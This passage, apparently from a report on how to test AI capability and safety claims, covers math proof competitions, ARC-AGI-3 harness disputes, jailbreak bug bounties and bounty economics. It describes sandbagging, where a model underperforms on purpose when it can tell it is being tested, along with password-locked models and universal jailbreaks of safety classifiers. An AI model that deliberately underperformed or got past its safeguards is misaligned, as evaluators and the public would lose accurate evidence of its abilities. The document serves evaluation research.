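Google reported no human intervention while Aletheia was producing its proofs, but had difficulty with grading. Seven experts read Aletheia's answer to problem 8, and five called it correct. All seven essentially agreed about the mathematics, including which steps were sketchy, but they disagreed about whether a proof with those gaps was "publishable after minor revisions", Google's interpretation of First Proof's standard.

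Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists better models, better harnesses and undisclosed help from mathematicians as possible reasons for the gap between the companies' eight problems and the public's three. Outsiders couldn't tell which of these applied, because each entrant had run its own system.

### The organizers take over the running and the grading

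For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran the systems themselves. Each system had to consist of code that called publicly available models, take all ten problems at once, and return its answers within 24 hours with no further interaction. The entry terms also let the organizers publish the code, answers and logs. The organizers started a fresh rented computer for each system, copied in the problems and collected the output. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed" rather than guaranteed, presumably because the models still ran on the companies' servers.

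The organizers also tightened secrecy by having contributors promise not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless its provider agreed to keep no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so the organizers could not try it beforehand. The models they did try, each with a limit of 30 minutes, solved none of the ten problems.

The four systems entered were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, one each from UCLA, Princeton, and a joint team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. They produced 39 answers. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee them, with two or three assigned to each answer. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that a referee's opinion of OpenAI could not affect the grade. The referees graded answers as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and either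 of the first two grades counted as a pass.

The line between minor and major revisions was hard to draw, so the organizers asked whether the referee would trust a specialist to fix the gap without checking the correction themselves. They also ruled that a correct, comprehensible proof should rank no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its citations. This rule mattered on problem 2, which three systems solved by closely following a published paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. Two of them never cited the paper. A journal would probably have rejected those two answers for plagiarism, but they passed under First Proof's rules.

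The blinding had a weak point because the editors, who turned the referees' recommendations into the final verdict, could see which system had written each answer. They published the referees' reports and their own reasoning, so anyone who suspects favoritism can at least check for it.

The ETH and Aarhus system, ProofCouncil, came first, passing six or seven problems depending on how borderline answers are counted. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four or five, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, and none made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's cost $117, though both relied mainly on the same model.

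### Who stayed out and who paid

OpenAI was the only large company to enter the second round. The public-model rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The organizers were partly responsible for the other companies' absence, because they turned down offers to test internal models, as Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. They wanted to inform mathematicians about systems that mathematicians could use.

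That is a sensible choice for claims about products, but it leaves the companies' strongest claims untested. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal tests, told Castelvecchi he would have liked to see the internal models to learn where the frontier really was. Organizers testing an unreleased model need another way to prevent hidden help, such as running the test themselves on a sealed copy.

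The money came from foundations and from unrestricted donations by Anthropic and OpenAI, with a further grant from Google.org pending at the time. Anthropic helped fund the test but did not enter it. The organizers had an obvious conflict of interest because they asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing. To limit this conflict, they spent the money on creating problems and on the referees, and none of it on the editors or directors.

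### The October results

The autumn round has reported. Thirty referees graded five systems on October 8 and 9, 2026, and First Proof (2026) announced the results on October 14. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Every problem fell to at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: four for MerLean, another harness built by an academic team, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.)

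| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organizers | The organizers |
| Models allowed | Any | Public only | Public only |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Blind referees | Blind referees, with negative marks |
| Best system | Aletheia, six by Google's count | ProofCouncil, six or seven | ProofCouncil, nine |
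| OpenAI's entry | At least five by its own count | Four or five | Seven |

The negative marks were new. Referees scored each answer from −1 to 1, and a blank scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it gains by answering only when p is above one half. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Humanize, whose submissions all contained major errors, would have done better to submit nothing. Organizers of skeptic-chosen tests might want similar marks if the claim is that a model knows when it is wrong, but not if the claim is only about how many tasks it can do.

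Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. Seven successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 35 to 93 percent, and nine successes with a rate from 55 to nearly 100 percent. The problems also change every round, because a set cannot be reused once it is published. First Proof plans the next round for January 2027.

First Proof is the fullest trial so far of secrecy, independent running and blind grading, but it was not strictly a skeptics' test. Its organizers and contributors are experts in their fields, and not all of them expected the models to fail. Lauren Williams, an organizer, said after the first round that they were "quite impressed". Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set problem 8 in the second round, estimated beforehand that a sufficiently advanced system had a 40 to 50 percent chance of giving a clear and correct verification. The problems were hard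 because the organizers asked for ones that needed a nonstandard insight. Nobody can calculate a targeting factor for them without a random sample of mathematicians' lemmas.

### Two settings and 25 points

First Proof let each entrant build its own harness, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, gave every model the same one. The shared harness led to a dispute in July 2026 over the foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

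OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out its plan again from the record of moves. When that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older material instead of dropping it. According to the daily digest MINT Research, the same model then scored 38.3 percent while producing a sixth as many tokens. In one game, where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six.

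ARC Prize called this "a real and useful result" but did not add it to its verified scores, which had a "no harness" rule. Under that rule, every model received the same observations, system prompt and action limits, and ARC Prize's own software kept track of the conversation. The rule was meant to stop developers from tailoring software to the test, deliberately or by accident.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, made a more useful distinction. He ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a developer had not built for the test and that all its customers could use. His one reservation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, was that using different settings for different companies could make scores harder to compare. He thought this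 acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

Chollet's line is better than the original rule because using the same harness for every model can still favor some of them. Discarding the reasoning hurts models that depend on it more than others. But OpenAI's figure did not show whether Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for which ARC Prize had verified a score of 30.2 percent, because OpenAI had run Sol on public games after looking for settings that suited it.

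ARC Prize has since begun to publish two scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. With a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9 percent and cost $19,000 to run instead of $26,000. ARC Prize ran both tests on games it had not made public, so this is much stronger evidence that such settings matter than OpenAI's July result.

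Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the difference to the software. The title goes too far, since the adapter supplies no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep more of its own work. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a provider adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Anyone who took July's 13.3 percent as a measure of what such models could do would have been badly wrong within weeks.

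### When a failure should count

The dispute suggests a rule for capability claims that a failure counts only if the developer had a fair chance to elicit the capability. The developer should know the format, receive a few practice items, and either supply the harness or approve it before the draw. Otherwise, a reported failure may come from a fault in the testing software.

METR's guidelines help to separate the two. They divide failures into three types, which testers should handle differently:

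| Type of failure | Example | What the tester does in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions | Fixes it and runs the item again |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Lets it stand |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Follows whichever policy the tester chose on the practice items |

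METR bases these types on its experience testing models. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

First Proof's second round shows why the policy on faults needs to be in writing. ProofCouncil has no grade for problem 6 because of a technical fault, while the organizers obtained ChatGPT's answer to the same problem on a separate retry. The Princeton team reported that at least four of its system's calls showed signs of a fault that had corrupted its runs. Each decision may have had good reasons, but a team that had lost narrowly could have disputed it.

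The obvious objection is that this rule lets developers explain away any failure. A developer can nearly always find a prompt that would have worked on a failed item, and then blame the skeptic's harness. Retries make this worse. If a model passes 70 percent of items on any one try, rerunning only its failures once raises the score to 91 percent without any improvement in the model.

The rules should limit what a developer may do after the test items are drawn. It can ask for a rerun only by naming a spurious fault, and a reviewer whom both sides accept should decide from the record of the run. Any fix should apply to every item, including those the model passed. METR expects a fix for a truly spurious fault to work on almost any kind of task, and the organizers can check this on unused items from the pool. If the score on those items rises too, the harness probably caused the failures. If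 only the failed items improve, the developer has patched those items and the original failures should still count.

OpenAI's two settings would probably have met these conditions, since they were general, available to every customer and useful across many games, but a prompt explaining how one of the games works would not. When the reviewer can't decide, the organizers can publish both scores, as ARC Prize now does. If a developer then claims that its next harness will do better, that claim needs a new test.

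The rule also depends on what the developer promised. If the developer promised that ordinary customers can rely on a product, the test should use the settings those customers get, and a failure should count even if an expert could have prevented it.

### When a low score suits the developer

All this assumes that the developer wants a high score. A developer that says its model lacks a dangerous ability wants a low one, and the model may underperform on purpose. The developer could have trained it to fail at certain tasks. A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, if it can tell a test from ordinary use and has learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks have unwelcome consequences.

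Keeping the test secret prevents a developer from training a model to fail particular items, but not from training it to do badly at a whole subject, such as virology. METR therefore recommends that testers work actively to bring out the ability, including with some additional training of the model. A small amount of training will often bring back a skill the model has merely learned not to show, whereas a model that never had the skill would usually need much more.

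For such claims, the skeptics should control the elicitation, and the rule on spurious failures has to work against the developer. METR counts a refusal on ethical grounds as a spurious failure, because a little training can often remove it, and lets testers mark the item as a success. Testers may use their judgment about reruns only to raise the score. METR treats a markedly lower score after reruns as evidence of gaming. Poor results on easy tasks are another warning sign, especially if the model does well on harder ones.

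Testers can also check whether their methods would catch a model that hides an ability. METR suggests trying them on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to act like a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The testers know the model has the ability and try to bring it out without the password. If they can't, a low score from the developer's model is poor evidence that it is safe.

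## Paying skeptics for the failures they find

A good test item can take days to write, and few skeptics can afford to write many unpaid. Paying for failures attracts more skeptics and gives them a reason to search hard, which makes the result more convincing when a model passes. Payment also gives skeptics a reason to submit bad items and developers a reason to reject good ones. Software companies have long faced both problems with bug bounties, and AI companies now offer bounties for flaws in their safeguards.

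### What each rule rewards

A bounty's scope is the list of products and failures the sponsor will pay for. Searchers concentrate on what is in scope and have little reason to report anything else. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered money for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT did not qualify. If the scope is vague, people send in speculative reports and hope that something counts. In a skeptic-chosen test, the two sides settle most of the scope when they agree on the claim.

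The sponsor must also decide what evidence a report needs. Anthropic pays nothing for an ordinary security report that is too vague for its staff to reproduce the problem. OpenAI (2026) runs a public bounty for harmful behavior by its products, and it accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. Such rules deter speculative reports, but they can also exclude serious failures. An attack that works 30 percent of the time earns nothing under OpenAI's rule, yet it would succeed against about 300 of every 1,000 users it reached.

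If every failure earns the same reward, searchers will look for the easiest and most trivial ones. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a sliding scale on which a critical security flaw earns the full reward, a less important one earns 80%, and a minor defect earns 10%. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

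Anthropic designed the scale to describe risk and has not said it will use it to set payments. Doing so would discourage deep search. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero for discoverability, so searchers would earn less for the jailbreaks that took the most work to find. A sponsor who wants deep search needs to pay for difficulty as well as severity.

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. This rewards speed, but a second searcher can work for weeks and get nothing. Duplicates are also useful evidence, because they help to estimate how many failures nobody has found yet. If two teams search independently, a standard estimate is

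total failures = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

Suppose team A finds 10 failures, team B finds 8, and 4 of the failures are on both lists. The estimated total is 20, and the teams have found 14 of them. If only one failure were on both lists, the estimate would be 80, with 63 still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will tend to find the easy failures. A small payment for duplicates would give teams a reason to keep reporting them, as long as the teams can't share their finds to collect twice.

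Whoever validates the reports can save the sponsor money by rejecting them. In the design Ozment discusses, a trusted third party checks each report, rates its severity and pays the finder, who has to supply a working demonstration so that the report is easy to check. Ozment adds that the third party should hold the prize money from the start. In AI bounties, the developer usually decides whether a report is valid. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, it concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim about its own product.

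Finally, the sponsor decides what finders may publish. Secrecy gives the developer time to fix a flaw, but it deprives the finder of public credit, which can be worth as much as the money. A secrecy requirement also doesn't stop a dishonest finder from collecting the reward and then selling the flaw to criminals before the developer fixes it. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before then. If the secrecy is permanent, a developer can pay for embarrassing failures and keep them hidden.

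### Rewards as a measure of security

A reward might also measure how hard a system is to break. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. A company can put a lower limit on this cost by offering a fixed reward for every new flaw and fixing each one until the reports stop. If nobody claims a $50,000 reward, in theory nobody can find a flaw for less than $50,000. Buying a flaw gives an upper limit, since a criminal could have bought it for the same price. A company could therefore show that its product was safer than a rival's if a reward for flaws in its own product went unclaimed and it bought a flaw in the rival's for less.

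Schechter also proposed starting with a small reward and raising it over time, so that the company doesn't overpay for easy finds. The reward drops back to its starting level after each report. In one of Ozment's examples, a reward that starts at $250 reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report.

When the reward rises over time, someone who has found a flaw can earn more by waiting to report it, and only the fear that another searcher will report it first makes them hurry. Searchers who know one another can agree to wait together. Ozment therefore advises sponsors to keep the number of searchers secret, but readers need that number to judge what an unclaimed reward means. A sponsor could satisfy both needs by publishing the number after the bounty closes.

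Developers can cheat too. Ozment points out that a developer could have an ally report a flaw the developer already knew about, to reset a large reward or use up the prize fund. He also points out that an honest company that pays for reports and fixes four flaws can look worse than a rival that has never searched for any.

Schechter's limit based on a purchase is much more reliable than the one based on an unclaimed reward, because a purchase proves that someone was willing to supply a flaw at that price.

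### Why nobody may claim $50,000

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made three objections to companies offering prizes for breaking their security products and taking the lack of a winner as proof that the products were secure.

His first objection was that most contests had arbitrary rules that real attackers would not follow. In the 1980s, the designers of an encryption method called FEAL offered a prize to anyone who could read one coded message. Nobody won, although cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by other means. His second objection was that nobody controls the search. Ten people who spend 100 hours each may all try the same things, and they may not be skilled. Third, he argued that the prizes were too small to attract experts. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of work, which was not enough time even to read through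 the code.

US prices have roughly doubled since then, so suppose an expert's hour now costs $250. A $50,000 reward then covers 200 hours, but only for someone who is certain to win. For everyone else,

expected profit = P(find) × P(paid) × reward − hours × hourly cost

Here P(find) is the chance of finding a qualifying failure, and P(paid) is the chance that the report comes first and the sponsor accepts it. Suppose an expert who works for 100 hours has a 5 percent chance of finding a failure and, after finding one, an 80 percent chance of being paid. The expected reward is 0.05 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $2,000, and the work costs $25,000. An expert who cares only about money won't start unless the reward exceeds $625,000. The $50,000 would therefore go unclaimed, even though at least one of twenty such experts would probably find a failure if they all tried.

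Suppose someone finds a jailbreak by accident, at no cost. Reporting it is worth $40,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that the report is rejected. If a criminal group offers $200,000, a dishonest finder will sell it to them. The reward would then go unclaimed even though the safeguards had failed.

Readers can learn much more from the hours that able people spent searching. Suppose weak safeguards give way on average once in 1,000 hours of expert search, and strong ones once in 20,000. If T is that average and the experts search for H hours, the chance that they find nothing is

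P(no find) = e^(−H/T)

After 3,000 hours, the chance of finding nothing is 5 percent for weak safeguards and 86 percent for strong ones, so finding nothing favors "strong" by about 17 to 1. After 100 hours, it favors "strong" by only 1.1 to 1. The size of the reward is not in the formula and matters only because it may persuade people to spend the hours searching.

Schneier made exceptions for contests on problems that experts already wanted to work on. He also defended his own company's contest, which offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its encryption method, Twofish. Entrants had the full design, and the rules did not define what counted as a winning attack. Such a prize suits skeptics because they can win it without breaking the system.

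### New searchers and old ones

Schneier's second objection raises the question of whether a sponsor should want more people or more hours from the same people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for companies. Programs with twice as many searchers had about 2.1 times as many finds, though this may be partly because programs with many flaws attract more searchers.

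Individuals, on the other hand, soon ran out of flaws they could find. Let k be the number of flaws one person has found in one program. The total reward grew roughly as k^1.40, but the chance of finding that many fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it fell as k^−0.45, and by the tenth find it was about a third of what it was for the first. Across all programs, the expected payoff rose slowly with the number of finds, which gave people a reason to switch programs. Maillart and colleagues think each searcher has particular skills and habits, and once a searcher has found what they can with those, the sponsor needs someone else.

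They therefore advise sponsors to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well. A test organizer could do the same by inviting five skeptics from different fields to nominate twelve items each, rather than asking one skeptic for sixty.

Searchers also lose interest over time. The rate of finds fell as t^−0.4 after a program's launch, so in the tenth week it was about 40 percent of the first week's rate, and after a year about 20 percent. Existing programs also received fewer reports when other companies launched new ones. A reward that nobody has claimed for a year may therefore mean that searchers have gone elsewhere, so anyone running a long-term bounty needs to report how many people are still trying.

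### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two rounds of testing in unusual detail. The classifiers are filters that check a user's messages to a model and the model's replies. Anthropic challenged people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer every question on a list of forbidden ones.

In the private round, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months testing a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. It opened that version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons.

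This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours between them on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak, a second had come close, and the other two had not met its definition. It had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass every question by any means, but it paid all four, a total of $55,000.

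If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second unbroken system. The private result was also weaker evidence than it sounded. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, 3,000 hours of searching will find none 44 percent of the time, so the two versions could have been equally strong despite the different results.

The payouts came to about $15 per hour of searching, far below what experts charge. Most participants earned nothing, so they must have come for the challenge, the publicity or a small chance of winning. Anthropic did not announce the prizes until the third day. People who search for fun are welcome, but they undermine the idea that the reward measures what it costs to break the system.

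Simon Willison, a software developer, had objected to the private round's all-or-nothing goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The public round's results support his objection, because all 339 participants passed the first question and an attacker may need only one answer.

Anthropic also disclosed problems with its automatic grader, which refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent on one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26 percent of all submissions would have had a different result on a second grading, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short. In other ways the setup helped the attackers. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real criminal would have to find out by experiment, and Anthropic left its defenses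 unchanged all week.

The next round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. It began with participants from the earlier program. Experienced participants learn the task faster, but based on Maillart's findings, they were also the most likely to have used up their best ideas.

Anthropic's ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted applicants free access to a model with its latest classifiers. It sets each reward at its sole discretion, using an internal scoring guide.

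### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI began a similar series in July 2025 with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which asked for one jailbreak that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed within weeks. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts, so a team could win money without a universal jailbreak. The GPT-5.5 round in April 2026 cut the list to five questions and no longer had a fixed second prize.

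On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program for its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It may also grant smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

| Bounty | Questions | Top reward | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first private round | 10 | $15,000 | Invited searchers |
| Anthropic, public round, February 2025 | 8 | $20,000 | Anyone |
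| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invited experts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invited experts |
| Anthropic, ongoing | Confidential | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | Set by OpenAI | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

OpenAI pays more for ordinary security flaws than for harmful behavior. It raised its top payout for security flaws to as much as $172,000 with bonuses in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its public bounty for harmful behavior excludes jailbreaks and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. We can't infer from these prices which kind of failure is harder to find, because companies also set them according to the harm they fear and the number of reports they can handle.

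OpenAI did not disclose in its July announcement how many people had entered the earlier rounds, how long they had searched or whether anyone had won. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed the $25,000, because a breach had alarmed it, or because too few good people had applied. These explanations have very different implications for how well the safeguards work, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

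### What outsiders can learn from a private bounty

Both companies have good reasons to select entrants, since the questions concern biological weapons and a successful jailbreak produces dangerous answers. But selection leaves fewer people searching for failures, which Maillart and colleagues list as a drawback of private bounties in general. It also lets the developer choose its own skeptics, and readers would not know if it turned down a well-known critic.

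The non-disclosure terms are broad. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. A participant who thinks the company wrongly refused to pay can't publish the evidence. Confidentiality protects the public when it covers methods, but it mostly protects the developer when it covers the number of searchers, hours, reports and payouts.

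In these bounties the developer also writes the questions, so skeptics choose how to attack the model but not which forbidden answers to seek. A filter might reliably block all five questions on the developer's list but miss a sixth that an outside biologist would have thought of first. To fix this, a few cleared specialists could write the questions and a neutral body could hold them. The specialists would not need to see one another's questions, and the developer would learn only whether each question was within the agreed claim.

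Anthropic's public round shows that a company can report its participants, hours, breaches and payouts. The same figures from a private program, signed by an outside auditor, would let readers estimate how strongly a year without reported breaches supports a claim of safety.

### Paying for time or for accurate forecasts

If skeptics are paid only for each failure they find, even excellent ones earn nothing when the model is good, and the best of them will find other work. One alternative is a flat fee for their time. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses advice to make bounties invitation-only, raise the price after each valid report and give talented researchers grants even if they find nothing. Trail of Bits objects that this is hardly different from hiring a consulting firm. It is a security firm and has an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is fair. Trail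 of Bits also asks how newcomers could earn an invitation without a chance to build a reputation.

A flat fee makes it easier to interpret a test in which nobody finds anything, because the sponsor knows who searched and for how long. But 3,000 hours of expert work at $250 an hour costs $750,000, more than thirteen times what Anthropic paid out in its public round. Skeptics paid a flat fee may also do shallow work, or go easy on a developer that might hire them again, so a neutral organizer should choose and pay them.

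Another option is to pay for accurate forecasts. Each skeptic states the probability p that the model will fail an item, and the organizers compare this with a baseline b, the model's failure rate on ordinary tasks. Let y be 1 if the model fails the item and 0 if it passes. The payment, based on a standard measure of forecasting accuracy called the Brier score, could be

payment = $1,000 × [(y − b)² − (y − p)²]

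With a baseline of 10 percent, a skeptic who forecasts a 60 percent chance of failure gains $650 if the model fails and loses $350 if it passes. If 60 percent is the true chance, the skeptic earns $250 on average. Exaggerating by claiming to be certain of a failure would cut that average to $90. A skeptic who knows no more than the baseline earns nothing. The forecasts also give readers a record of how well each skeptic understands the model.

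Paying for forecasts works badly for rare failures. A skeptic who correctly raises the chance of a breach from one in a thousand to one in a hundred has learned something important about a safety claim, but would earn about eight cents. It also doesn't deter skeptics from choosing broken items, because anyone who knows the answer key is wrong can confidently forecast a failure. None of the Anthropic and OpenAI bounties described here pays for forecasts, so this remains a proposal.

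### Deposits from both sides

Skeptics could put down a deposit for each item and lose it if reviewers reject the item as broken. Bounty designers have proposed a similar fee for each report to cover the cost of checking it. Such charges can make people suspicious. In *The Doghouse*, Schneier (2006) described a code-breaking contest with a $5,000 prize and a $100 entry fee and commented, "Sounds like a scam to me." A refundable deposit is less objectionable, especially if a neutral party holds it and the developer never receives the money.

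The developer can also back its claim with money. In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a system in which anyone who submits a result posts a bond. Others then have a fixed period to challenge it. If someone does, a verifier who has also posted a bond decides who is right, and the loser's money can go to the winner. Another challenger can dispute the verifier's decision, and this continues until a decision goes unchallenged. Shi and Joo suggest using the system for AI evaluation, for example to back a claim that a model rejects prohibited requests.

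They calculate how large the bond must be to make checking worthwhile. If F is the cost of proving an error and P is the estimated chance that there is one, the bond B must satisfy

B > F / P

If a check costs $5,000 and the claim has a 10 percent chance of being false, the bond must exceed $50,000 for a skeptic to expect a profit. If the chance is 1 percent, the bond must exceed $500,000, so the most trustworthy developers would have to post the largest bonds to get anyone to check their claims.

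Challengers may have to post a bond too, which they lose if their challenge fails. With a challenger's bond of $10,000 in the 10 percent example, the developer's bond must exceed

($5,000 + 0.9 × $10,000) / 0.1 = $140,000

A deposit that seems modest next to the prize can therefore keep most skeptics away unless the developer nearly triples its own.

Shi and Joo, who work at Operator Labs, argue that honesty is the only rational strategy when the condition holds. They present no experiment, and their argument has a gap when everyone trusts the developer, because P is then close to zero, nobody pays to check, and a dishonest developer can get away with a false claim. Shi and Joo partly recognize this and suggest subsidizing some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit, which amounts to paying a flat fee. The system also works only for claims that someone can disprove at a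 reasonable cost, and it needs verifiers who can recognize the proof.

### A mix that discourages unfair items

An invented example shows how these payments work together. A careful skeptic spends $150 worth of time on each item, and 90 percent of the items are sound. A careless skeptic spends $10 worth of time on each, and 20 percent are sound. The model fails 40 percent of sound items and every broken one. If there is a fairness check, it catches all the broken items and no sound ones. The table gives each skeptic's average profit per item, and its last column gives the careful skeptic's profit if the model passes every sound item.

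| Payment | Careful skeptic | Careless skeptic | Careful skeptic, very good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per failure, no fairness check | +$80 | +$430 | −$100 |
| $500 per failure, with a fairness check | +$30 | +$30 | −$150 |
| The same, plus a $100 deposit | +$20 | −$50 | −$160 |
| $180 per accepted item, $100 per failure, $100 deposit | +$38 | −$46 | +$2 |

Without a fairness check, the bounty mainly pays people to write broken items. With the check alone, careless skeptics still earn as much per item as careful ones and can write fifteen items in the same time. The deposit makes carelessness unprofitable, but anyone who tests a very good model still loses money. Moving most of the payment to a fee for accepted items solves this and costs the sponsor only about 11 percent more per careful item than the third scheme.

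The fee gives skeptics a new incentive to spend $10 on an easy but sound item and collect $180. The quota per skeptic limits how often anyone can do this. Organizers can also stop paying fees to people whose items, over several tests, have a targeting factor close to 1. For safety claims, where a single breach matters a great deal, they could add a large prize for each serious failure, paid from money the developer has already deposited with a neutral party.

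Deposit schemes depend on fair reviewers. If reviewers wrongly rejected a quarter of the sound items, the careful skeptic in the last scheme would go from earning $38 per item to losing $34. A hostile panel could also use deposits to drive critics away. Skeptics should therefore lose a deposit only when the panel names a specific defect that the skeptic could have found with ordinary care, and get it back when the experts merely disagree. Skeptics who can't afford to pay a deposit upfront could have any lost deposits deducted from their fees at the end.

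## How tests set by doubters of AI have turned out

Several people who doubt the boldest claims about AI have set or accepted public tests of those claims, some for money and some to settle an argument. None of these tests followed the whole protocol, but each shows what happened to the agreed terms once the results came in.

### Two research papers by an AI agent

Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI agents will soon do AI research on their own. In 2026, CRUX, a group of researchers led from Princeton University, tested whether agents can do this. Some of its core members have a reputation for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

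Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, use a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences instead, but conference reviewing is inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

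CRUX used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first was a study of whether researchers can break an AI model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was an attempt to design an alarm that goes off when a model for analyzing tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. The team fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but did not help with the research.

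The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. In the first, the agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on one method after five hours. In the second, the agent tried a few possible warning signals inside the model and concluded that no such signal could help, which Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent. They also consulted their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and mostly responded by adding caveats.

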